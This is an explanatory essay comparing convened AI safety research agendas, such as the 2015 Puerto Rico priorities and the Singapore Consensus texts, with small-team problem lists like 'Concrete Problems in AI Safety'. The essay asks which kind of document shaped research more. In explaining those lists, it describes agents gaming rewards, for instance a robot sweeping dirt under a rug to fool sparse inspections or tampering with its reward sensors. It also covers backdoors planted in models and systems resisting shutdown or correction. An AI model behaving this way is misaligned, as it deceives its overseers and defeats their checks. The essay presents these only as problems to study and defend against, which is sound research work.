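# Convened consensus agendas and small-team problem lists in AI safety: which shaped research more, and why

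## The two kinds of document and what it means to shape research

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because a system is faulty, people misuse it, or people lose control of it. The field is young, and its researchers disagree about where to start. Since 2015, groups of them have published documents that set out which problems most need work. Some were written for students looking for a topic, others for funders and governments.

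A convened agenda is a statement of research priorities that comes out of an organised meeting and that the participants endorse or review, whoever drafted it. A small-team problem list is a set of open research problems that a few authors write on their own authority. It is hard to tell which kind has changed research more, and why, partly because many of the same people have worked on both.

### The main cases

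The earliest of the main convened agendas came out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank that ran it, reports that about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics met there to identify promising research directions. According to CRASSH, a humanities research centre in Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-organised the conference and CSER's Jaan Tallinn paid for it. The conference produced an open letter with a list of priorities attached. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) presents that list as an article, though the text dates from 2015.

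The Singapore Conference on AI did something similar ten years later, on the grounds that the field needed research areas "that are broadly agreed to be valuable". A meeting in April 2025 led to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), and a second in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The two best-known small-team lists are shorter and more technical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five problems related to accidents in machine learning systems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revises and widens that list into four problem areas. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because it has 42 authors but didn't come out of a meeting.

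| Document | Year | Drafters | Endorsers or contributors | Headline problems | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 2015 | 3 authors | over 8,000 signatures on the letter | 4 technical areas, besides economics, law and ethics | organisers of the Puerto Rico conference |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | 6 authors | none beyond the authors | 5 | no outside body named |
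| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 | 4 authors | none beyond the authors | 4 | no outside body named |
| Anwar and colleagues | 2024 | 42 authors, 16 of them advisers | none beyond the authors | 18 | no outside body named |
| *The Singapore Consensus* | 2025 | 8-member planning committee, 5 writing coordinators (one person on both) | over 100 participants from 11 countries | 3 areas | Singapore, as host |
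| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | 2026 | 7 writing coordinators under a 14-member steering committee | over 100 participants from 13 countries | 4 areas | Singapore, as host |

A convened agenda can have fewer drafters than a problem list. In the table, the shortest author list belongs to a convened agenda, the 2015 priorities, and the longest to a document that nobody convened. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Dewey worked, recorded soon after the conference that three people first drafted the priorities. Those three credit Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah with major input to the first version, so five might be a fairer count.

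The two kinds of document differ in who asked for them and who endorsed them. The Puerto Rico organisers wanted their meeting to produce research directions, and the Singapore organisers wanted a synthesis from theirs. People who had not drafted the text then signed it or commented on it. Amodei and colleagues thank the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish, but they name no body that commissioned the work, and no outside signatory shares responsibility for their choice of five problems. A funder who disliked the choice could dismiss it as six people's taste. It is harder to dismiss a document with a hundred names on it that way, which is one reason to convene people.

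Endorsement is hard to measure, though. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, gives over 70 signatories, close to the attendance in Puerto Rico. The Future of Humanity Institute's account gives more than 5,000. The figure was nearly 7,000 by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute later gave over 8,000. Most of these people cannot have helped choose the priorities. Their signatures measure how widely the letter circulated and how agreeable its general message was. The people named in the Singapore document, by contrast, attended and had the chance to comment on drafts, but they contributed as individuals and did not commit their employers. Their being listed also doesn't show that they would have ranked the priorities in the same way.

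### A crowd without a meeting

The paper by Anwar and colleagues is a useful borderline case because the number of names on a document and the act of convening usually go together, but here they do not. Its title page marks 14 people as major contributors and 16 as advisers. Its 18 challenges fall into three groups: scientific understanding of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), methods for developing and deploying them, and sociotechnical problems such as misuse and governance. The challenges come with more than 200 research questions, each meant to be roughly the size of a graduate thesis.

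In some ways this looks like a convened agenda. The authors preferred challenges that were "relatively undisputed" and left out speculative ones, as one would expect of a text that a hundred people had to approve. They also contrast their work with the public agendas of AI companies, which in their view lack diversity and mostly promote what the companies already do. The work also went through review, but by a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, rather than by the participants of a meeting.

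Anwar and colleagues' paper is closer to the problem lists in its mandate, because no host asked its 42 authors for a synthesis. They place it in the same line of work as the 2016 and 2021 lists, which they criticize for lacking an explicit focus on language models. Strictly, it fits neither kind, since 42 authors are not a small team. It is still useful as a check on the comparison, because if convened agendas have an effect that this paper lacks, the number of contributors is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

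### Five things a document can change

"Shaping research" covers at least five different effects, and a document may lead in one of them while trailing in another.

Influence on vocabulary is the easiest to observe. Amodei and colleagues gave problems short names, among them reward hacking (a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend) and scalable oversight (supervising a system when judging each of its actions is too costly or too hard for people). The second name was not quite settled, since their abstract uses "scalable supervision". Eight years later Anwar and colleagues used "scalable oversight" as a heading, treating it as an established term. But shared wording doesn't always show influence. Russell and colleagues explain verification with the question "Did I build the system right?", and the same question appears in the glossary of *The Singapore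 Consensus*. It may have come from Russell and colleagues, especially since Russell and Tegmark sat on the Singapore planning committee. But verification is a central concept in systems engineering, as the glossary notes, and both groups could have taken the question from there.

The choice of research problem matters more and is harder to see. A researcher may drop one project and begin another because a document made the second look tractable, or may carry on exactly as before and describe the work in new terms, often to win a grant. From outside, this relabelling can look like a real change of problem. The difference is easier to see when a document contains a proposal specific enough to trace. For instance, Amodei and colleagues proposed training a speech recognition system on a standard dataset so that its confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech. A paper that reports that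 experiment and cites the proposal is a much better sign of uptake, meaning work that demonstrably takes its problem or wording from a document, than a paper that mentions the list in its first paragraph.

Elon Musk attended the Puerto Rico conference and decided to sponsor a $10 million grant programme. The Future of Humanity Institute lists the programme as a further outcome of the meeting, but it is not clear that the document written there led to the funding, so the programme is uncertain evidence that convened agendas shaped research more. Musk might have paid even if the participants had written nothing, though the document's priorities might still have affected how the money was spent. A call for proposals (a funder's public invitation to apply for grants, which states what it will fund) can help show whether they did, but it is little evidence of why Musk gave the money.

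Institutions are the organisations, posts, courses and regular meetings that outlast a publication. The Singapore exchange has already become a recurring event, and its second meeting produced an updated agenda and a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight. A four-author paper has no secretariat to revise it, although its authors may later teach from it or hire people to work on it.

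The last channel is official attention, from governments and international bodies, and it matters whose attention it is. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the Singapore Consensus as a milestone, but it is the host country's own account. Official attention also isn't limited to convened agendas. A workshop programme from Carnegie Mellon University lists Ed Felten of the White House science office alongside Mallah, who had helped with the 2015 priorities, and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain.

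Each document's stated aims suggest where to look for its influence. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly to help junior researchers find a direction, so their success would show in dissertations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is meant to inform research funding and support policy frameworks, and it includes a chapter that sorts the priorities by policy area. Citations alone would therefore be an unfair measure of its success.

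### What would have happened anyway

A document's counterfactual influence is the difference between what researchers did and what they would have done without it. Counting the work that followed a document doesn't measure this, because what researchers would have done has to be inferred. The inference is easier for some problems than for others. Amodei and colleagues say that distributional shift (a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions in which it is used) already had a sizable literature in 2016, whereas reward hacking and unwanted side effects had less. A 2018 paper on distributional shift that cites them would probably have been written anyway. A similar paper on side effects is more likely to reflect their influence, though the citation doesn't prove it.

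The two kinds of document also influenced each other. A group photograph that the Future of Life Institute (2015) published from Puerto Rico includes Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the 2016 list with four others the next year. Christiano had support from a Future of Life Institute grant at the time. The 2016 list cites the 2015 letter and priorities, and Hendrycks and colleagues credit both earlier documents. *The Singapore Consensus* in turn drew on Anwar and colleagues and on work by Hendrycks, and both Hendrycks and Steinhardt contributed to it. Without the Puerto Rico meeting, the 2016 list might have come out later, or been different, or been just the same, so any credit given to the list may belong in part to the meeting.

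Three confounders, that is, other causes that could produce the same pattern as influence, come up again and again.

One problem is timing, because people write agendas when a subject is already rising. Russell and colleagues called theirs a natural continuation of earlier efforts, among them a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). When the Future of Humanity Institute welcomed the 2015 letter, it pointed to its own research and to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Two of the people who wrote the 2016 list had already written informally about safety. The Future of Life Institute claims that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before its Puerto Rico meeting. That may well be true, but the claim comes from the convener and does not show that the meeting caused what came next. Dated records help most. A grant or paper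 that precedes a document cannot be its effect, and the history of a single problem can show whether work on it was already speeding up. Neither can prove that a later paper would not have been written without the document.

The authors' fame and positions also make it hard to isolate a document's influence. Russell is co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the first signatories of the 2015 letter included the president of the AAAI and all three founders of Google DeepMind. The 2016 list was written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Such people can steer research by hiring, supervising and talking to colleagues, whether or not they publish a list. Fame can also result from a document. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), for a later convened meeting, introduces Dario Amodei first as co-author of a recent paper. The most telling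 evidence is uptake by researchers who never worked for the authors, studied with them or received their funding. Grant records and citing papers both name people, so these researchers can be identified, though slowly. A bare citation count mixes them with the authors' friends and students.

When the number of AI papers multiplies, nearly every early paper gains citations, including those that changed nobody's mind. Shares are therefore safer measures than totals, such as the fraction of safety papers that take up a given problem, or a document's citations relative to those of other papers of the same age and subject. Likewise, a larger sum of grants for a topic may only reflect a larger overall budget. The 2016 list has had ten years to gather readers and the 2026 consensus about three months, so a low citation count for the consensus is almost no evidence yet about its influence.

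Testimony gets closer than any count to showing what would have happened without a document, because researchers can say what they were planning to do before they read it. It is also the evidence most exposed to bad memory and politeness. Other sciences offer more cases, and some have had both kinds of agenda for longer, but comparisons with them can show only what such documents tend to do. Finding out whether the 2016 list or the 2015 letter had that effect in AI safety requires the field's own records.

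## What the 2016 and 2021 problem lists ask researchers to do

Amodei and colleagues confine their 2016 list to accidents, meaning cases where a system built for a particular task does something harmful that its designer did not expect. Most of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The rule that assigns the reward is a kind of objective function, the formal measure of success that a designer gives a learning system. For a speech recogniser, this might be the share of words it gets wrong.

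"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. Negative side effects and reward hacking arise when the objective function itself is wrong, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. With scalable oversight, the objective is sound but impractical to check often. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern systems that have the right objective but learn badly, because they have seen too little data or the wrong data, or because their model of the world is too simple. This sorting is useful because more data may fix a fault in learning but not a wrong objective.

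An imaginary robot that cleans offices illustrates all five problems.

### Two ways to get the objective wrong

A negative side effect is damage to some part of the environment that the objective function ignores. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot could damage in an office.

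Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest a general penalty on impact. The simplest version subtracts from the reward the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the room's current and starting states. This fails because the robot would then resist every change, including those made by other people. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still isn't always harmless, such as when the robot is carrying something heavy. The comparison also depends on how one describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

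Another approach is to penalise the robot for getting into positions where it could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of influence, empowerment, is the most information that an agent's possible actions can carry about its future state. But empowerment measures the precision of control rather than the size of the effect, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives its owner one bit of control, the same as a light switch.

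*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests a modest experiment in which an agent moves a block through a toy environment full of vases. The researcher rearranges the vases for every episode (one complete run of the task) and tests whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to. If it does, the researcher can move to real environments.

Reward hacking happens when an agent can satisfy its objective in an easy way that its designer didn't intend. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans up can make more. Amodei and colleagues argue that such cases have general causes and are not just mistakes by individual designers. An agent often sees only part of its environment, so its reward has to rest on imperfect perception. A measure that tracks success in ordinary use may stop doing so when a system optimises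 it hard. The amount of bleach a robot uses normally reflects how much it cleans, but a robot with bleach use as its objective could pour the bottle down the drain. The reward also has to be computed in a physical device, such as a sensor or a chip, that a capable agent could tamper with.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists ten possible defences against reward hacking and calls them preliminary. One is to make the reward function an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly but a person would rate low. Another is the trip wire, a deliberate weakness that an honest agent would leave alone. Exploiting it raises an alarm, although a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap. For experiments, the paper suggests extending the "delusion box", an existing test environment in which standard agents distort their own perception to appear successful. It calls for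 versions in which the opportunity arises naturally, such as a physics simulation where the agent can alter the light reaching its sensors, and for learning methods that pursue the real goal anyway.

### Scalable oversight, worked through

The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object. But in Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei told the risk researcher Seth Baum that nobody would sell such a robot, because its owner might as well do the cleaning. The research problem is to make the robot behave nearly as well while asking far fewer questions.

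Amodei and colleagues formalise this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An agent earns a true reward R_i in each of N episodes, but it sees the reward in only a small fraction of them, rather than in all of them as it ordinarily would. The researcher still judges it on the total, R_1 + … + R_N. A crude method is to learn only from the episodes where the agent sees the reward, but this is usually very slow. The challenge is to use the other episodes too, and to learn almost as fast as if the agent saw every reward.

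A small example with invented numbers shows how that could work. The robot cleans an office on 100 evenings, using routine A on 50 and routine B on the other 50. A thorough inspection takes the owner two hours and produces a score from 0 to 10. Inspecting every evening would take 200 hours, so the owner inspects five evenings per routine, which takes 20 hours. The robot's camera records every evening whether the floor looks clean. On the ten inspected evenings, the owner gives an 8 whenever the floor looks clean and a 2 whenever it looks dirty.

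| Routine | Clean floors, inspected evenings | Average true score | Clean floors, other evenings | Predicted average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 5.6 | 36 of 45 | 6.8 |
| B | 2 of 5 | 4.4 | 18 of 45 | 4.4 |

On the inspected evenings alone, A leads by 1.2 points, but this is weak evidence because one more dirty floor among A's five would have lowered its average to B's 4.4. The inspections also taught the robot what a clean-looking floor is worth, and it can apply that to the other 90 evenings. It predicts 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 for A and 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 for B. One different evening would now move either prediction by only 0.13 points, so the robot gets a comparison from ten inspections that would otherwise have required many more.

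The weakness is that the proxy can be wrong. Suppose the robot finds a routine C, which sweeps the dirt under the rug. The floor always looks clean, so the predicted score is 8, though an inspection would give 1. If each evening has a one-in-ten chance of inspection, the robot could use C for 20 evenings and still have a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that the owner inspects none of them. Amodei and colleagues argue that rare but reliable scores would discourage this kind of hiding, because hiding breaks the link between the proxy and the real reward. In this example, the scores would discourage it only after an inspection had caught C. They are most interested in the version where the agent chooses which episodes to have scored. That version would help here because the robot could request an inspection the first time it tried C and learn the routine's real score immediately.

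"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes first training an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, or swing up a pendulum, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. It describes success as likely because the rewards are so simple. The next step is Atari games, where an agent might ask for its score at the moment an enemy ship explodes, followed by tasks such as robot locomotion, with a person supplying the rewards. The paper also suggests hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent delegates to sub-agents and rewards them itself, so that the top-level agent can learn from very sparse rewards.

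Little of this was entirely new. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites a 2014 study that had already trained a reward predictor on direct human feedback, and its account of semi-supervised reinforcement learning draws heavily on an informal essay by one of its six authors. The list added a name and a starting experiment to an idea that was already public, so it is harder to tell how much the list influenced later work on that idea.

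### Learning without doing damage

An agent that never tries anything unfamiliar can't discover better ways to act. Safe exploration means trying new things without causing harm that outweighs what the agent learns. The cleaning robot should experiment with mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Common exploration methods choose actions at random or treat untried actions as good, and neither is designed to avoid danger.

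Engineers often prevent dangerous exploration by hard-coding a rule, such as one that overrides a helicopter's learned behaviour and makes it climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues suggest exploring in simulation as far as possible, or letting the agent explore freely only where it can recover from its worst action, as a small drone can when it is high above the ground. They call this arguably the most studied of the five problems, and they mainly ask for a shared test, a set of toy environments with many different kinds of pitfall, each predictable enough for a clever agent to avoid.

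The problem of distributional shift arises when, for example, a robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals uses them in an office or tries to wash the office pets. In Conn's transcript, Amodei gave Baum a real example, a Google photo application that labelled black people as gorillas. He attributed this partly to training photographs that mostly showed white people. He thought the system should have recognised that it was seeing something unfamiliar and been careful about labelling it.

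More formally, a system learns from data with distribution p_0 and then meets data with distribution p\*. Amodei and colleagues want it to perform well on p\* often, and to know when it is performing badly. One established method gives each training example x the weight p\*(x)/p_0(x), so that examples more common in use than in training count for more. If accented speech made up 2% of the training recordings and 40% of speech in use, each accented recording would get a weight of 20. A handful of recordings can dominate the result. The method also assumes that the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Nobody can test this without correct answers from the new setting, so the system could fail without anyone noticing. A cruder alternative is to train on several different distributions, which one of the six researchers had found useful in speech recognition.

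"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposes an experiment with speech recognition. The recogniser may do poorly on noisy or accented speech, as long as its stated confidence falls to match and its performance on ordinary speech doesn't suffer.

### What the 2016 list was for

According to Conn's transcript, Amodei told Baum that two existing bodies of writing had left him unsatisfied. Machine-learning papers dealt with parts of the problem, but they were scattered across applications and often predated the recent advances in neural networks. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, from outside the field, had written about machines far more intelligent than people. Amodei found their work thought-provoking, but as a researcher he wanted problems he could test on systems that existed or soon would. He argued that if an experiment shows a system has only part of a problem, the researcher can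 adjust and try again.

Google and OpenAI, where his colleagues worked, explained the list in similar terms. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman noted that many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was already possible, and conceded that many of the problems were not new.

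Amodei and colleagues cite the 2015 open letter on the importance of the subject, and note that the priorities attached to it discuss accidents more briefly, alongside several other topics. They also mention a call from more than 20 years earlier to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. They acknowledge that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies very advanced AI, had already examined some of the same problems, but at what they call a more philosophical level. They say experimental work on modern learning systems was missing. The 2015 priorities had endorsed such work in general but had not set out the experiments.

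Amodei reported a warm reception, even from Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher who had argued publicly against long-term worries. He thought researchers like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, which the list avoided by posing problems that someone could sit down and write a paper on. Two other early endorsements deserve less weight. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the list a milestone in setting concrete research objectives, but she had given its authors detailed feedback on it. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommended the list as a guide to the research the organisation would be most excited to fund, and disclosed that four of the list's six authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation. Etzioni's praise is better evidence that the list reached people who had not already agreed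 with its authors, though the evidence for that praise comes mostly from Amodei.

### What changed by 2021

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt helped write both lists, with four others in 2016 and two others in 2021. Because of this overlap, a theme that appears in both lists shouldn't be counted as independent agreement.

Hendrycks and colleagues sort research by the kind of protection it provides, rather than by where the design went wrong. They use a wet floor as an example. A fan that dries the floor removes the hazard, a warning sign helps people avoid it, and a young adult who slips is less likely to be badly hurt than an elderly person. Systemic safety corresponds to the fan, monitoring to the sign, and robustness to the sturdier body. Alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous. They recommend work on all four so that if one layer fails, the others can still protect people,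 an approach known as defence in depth.

Robustness means coping with rare events and deliberate attacks. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or printed on someone's shirt, and a self-driving car has to handle all of these. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for tests built from extreme and unfamiliar situations. They also criticise the field for concentrating on attacks that change an image too slightly to notice, when a real attacker has no reason to be so subtle.

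Monitoring helps people notice that something is wrong. It includes detecting unusual inputs and misuse, and checking calibration: when a system gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain 70% of the time. It also includes finding functions hidden inside a model. For example, an attacker who tampers with the training data of a face-recognition lock could make it open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The suggested research is a contest in which some researchers plant such backdoors and others look for them. Large models can also acquire abilities that nobody planned, as GPT-3 did with arithmetic, so another suggestion is for research groups to scan new models for dangerous abilities.

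Hendrycks and colleagues use "alignment" to cover the difficulties of giving a system good goals: writing down values such as wellbeing, getting a system to act on them, preventing it from gaming an approximate measure, and avoiding unintended consequences. In one example of gaming, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. They propose making learned reward functions resistant to attack, because an agent that searches for errors in its reward behaves much like an attacker.

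Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people use AI. Here the authors ask for machine learning that detects intrusions and repairs insecure code, and for forecasting tools that could help leaders make better decisions in a crisis.

The five problems of 2016 fared unevenly in this new arrangement:

| 2016 problem | Nearest counterpart in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Unintended consequences, under alignment |
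| Reward hacking | Proxy gaming, under alignment |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; proxy gaming includes checking claims that people can't verify quickly |
| Safe exploration | No heading; a brief call for constraints and caution |
| Distributional shift | Rare events, under robustness; also anomaly detection and calibration, under monitoring |

The largest addition in the 2021 list is attackers, who appear in all four of its areas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had listed security and abuse as related subjects but set them aside. The other main addition, unplanned abilities, reflects the arrival of large pretrained models. Reinforcement learning also lost its central place. Hendrycks explained in a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, that most machine-learning researchers don't use it and can often study the relevant problems better without it.

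Each of the 2016 problems ends with a proposed experiment, sometimes specific enough for a student to start the next day. The 2021 list instead offers broader "directions", so a newcomer still has to design the first experiment. An appendix partly makes up for this by rating each problem for importance, neglect and tractability, which can help a newcomer choose a field. Machine learning for cybersecurity gets top marks for neglect and tractability, while resistance to attack gets the lowest mark for neglect because so many people already work on it.

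The 2021 list was also more openly strategic. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and thought that arguments about superhuman AI would never attract so many. He and his co-authors therefore avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and only hinted at threats to human survival. He also reported that well-informed reviewers disagreed about parts of the alignment section, which some found unimportant and others critical. The small team included most directions instead of settling the dispute.

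### The setting of real failures

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare three of the 2016 problems with real failures. They conclude that the 2016 vocabulary captures some of what goes wrong but leaves out the people and organisations around the system. The newest works they cite date from 2020, so they probably wrote the paper before the 2021 list appeared.

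For safe exploration, they look at two fatal crashes involving cars that companies were in effect testing on public roads. In both cases, people failed to use an available safety mechanism. An Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot but had come to rely on it too heavily.

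Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. They use it to argue that a harmful side effect need not be an oversight, since the people who control a system may know about the harm and accept it because others bear it. They also point to harms that occur before a system does anything, such as poor pay for the workers who label its training data.

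For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe describe IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The programme closed before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe suggest that the right response is sometimes to recognise that a task doesn't suit machine learning.

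Not all of this criticism is sound. Uber's car failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, which looks more like distributional shift than like an agent experimenting with risky actions. The Netflix case faults Amodei and colleagues for omitting privacy, which they had explicitly left to others. They had also warned that methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers. But the Uber and Tesla cases seriously weaken the idea that one can explain an accident by finding the faulty step in the technical design. A researcher could solve all five problems as stated without helping a company whose managers don't check on their operators.

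The 2021 list only partly addresses the four cases. Hendrycks and colleagues write that machine learning systems "do not exist in a vacuum", and they discuss Boeing's 737 MAX, whose design shortcuts under competitive pressure led to two crashes and 346 deaths. But the two research problems under systemic safety are better cyber defence and better forecasting, and neither would have helped in any of the four cases. Other parts of the list are more relevant. Calibration might help a driver know when to stop trusting the autopilot, and the call for models that adapt to a changing world fits Watson's trouble with the new drug. The list offers very little on Uber or Netflix. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that companies invade privacy and cut corners on safety, but they use these facts to motivate technical work and leave policy and governance largely to others.

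They chose this deliberately, acknowledging that "techno-solutionism has limitations" and explaining that they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers. Hendrycks described the systemic section as technical research for reducing governance risks. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), which introduced the list to a wider audience, covered robustness, monitoring and alignment but left out systemic safety. The second list therefore covers a wider range of technical tasks and acknowledges that organisations matter, but it doesn't include research on how a safety culture fails.

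The small number of authors does not explain this gap. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) later made a similar complaint about the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed survey by a large panel of experts.

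## How convened agendas are drafted and what they ask for

A convened agenda needs the consent of dozens of people who may agree on little beyond the need for more safety research, while a small team can publish whatever its members agree on. Needing such broad consent affects both how a convened agenda is written and what it asks for.

### The 2015 priorities

The Puerto Rico conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place over the weekend of 2 January 2015. The Future of Humanity Institute sent much of its research staff. Nick Bostrom spoke about research on the safety of superintelligence and Michael Osborne about the effect of automation on employment, and both subjects appear in the priorities.

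Russell and colleagues took input from the attendees and thanked 18 people by name for their comments. Among them are Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies the economics of automation, Ryan Calo, who had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission, and Heather Roff, who had written about autonomous weapons. The priorities cover all three subjects and cite all three people. At least eight of the 18 appear in the references. The drafters may simply have asked experts they already knew for comments, but this overlap would also be expected if each specialist who read a draft made sure it covered their own field.

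The letter that the public signed is much shorter. Its one recommendation is to expand research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Oren Etzioni and Eliezer Yudkowsky both signed it despite disagreeing about long-term risks, so the recommendation settles little of their disagreement.

The attached document starts with short-term research. Its economic questions include which jobs will disappear first and whether GDP per head will still be a useful measure in a heavily automated economy. Its legal questions include who should be liable for self-driving cars. Even if the cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. Other questions concern privacy and whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law.

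The next four topics are in computer science. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Validity covers what can still go wrong after such a proof, since φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong thing to require. The example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. This problem appears in the 2016 list as reward hacking. Security is about preventing outsiders from manipulating a system, and control is about whether people can still correct it once it is operating.

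Russell and colleagues then apply the same four topics to systems that might one day outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder when a system can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a powerful formal system from verifying a similar successor in the obvious way. Control becomes harder because avoiding being switched off helps a system complete its task. The drafters therefore ask for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. Using the same headings for both periods probably helped, since an engineer working on cars and a theorist of superintelligence could each find their subject in the document.

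When Russell and colleagues published the priorities in *AI Magazine* that December, they warned that these were examples, not an exhaustive list. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical agenda on threats to human survival, described many of its research directions as approaches to the "broader priorities" of 2015. That is probably fair, but so much possible work on AI safety fits under one of the 2015 document's headings that it is hard to credit the document with later work.

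### How the Singapore texts came about

The Singapore organisers used a more formal procedure and described it in print. The eight-member planning committee for *The Singapore Consensus* first prepared a consultation draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen other research agendas and surveys. The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending the conference, and participants commented on it in writing and in person. After several rounds of revision, the writers published a text meant to contain "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", with the contributors' names at the front.

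The published account mentions no vote and doesn't record which comments the writers rejected or how much the final text differs from the draft. A committee that writes the first draft has a great deal of influence over this kind of process, because participants respond to its outline and choice of topics rather than starting from scratch.

The 2026 text went through the same steps, except that it started from the 2025 one.

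| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Starting point | a new synthesis of existing agendas | the 2025 text |
| Areas | risk assessment, development, control | the same three, plus societal resilience |
| Main additions | – | a companion report on AI agents; priorities sorted by policy area |

Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers methods that researchers apply before a system's release, and control covers monitoring and intervention afterwards. Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or quickly repairing newly found software flaws. It was a subsection under control in 2025, but the 2026 writers made it a separate area because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention would not be enough.

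The companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs for its task) and interruptibility (making sure people can stop it). The principles are mostly rules of good practice with open research questions attached. The organisers added them because companies were already deploying agents widely. The chapter on policy areas is written for officials. It sorts the research priorities under seven concerns they would recognise, such as cyber misuse, child safety and mental health, and explains what is at stake in each.

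Both Singapore texts are narrower than the 2015 priorities in some respects. They leave out policy research and concentrate on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The 2026 text explicitly excludes self-driving cars, which Russell and colleagues had used as their main example of a control problem. But all three documents quote the same 1994 warning by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone can make them credibly safe. This makes it more likely that the Singapore drafters also took their question about verification from the 2015 text.

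### One problem in three wordings

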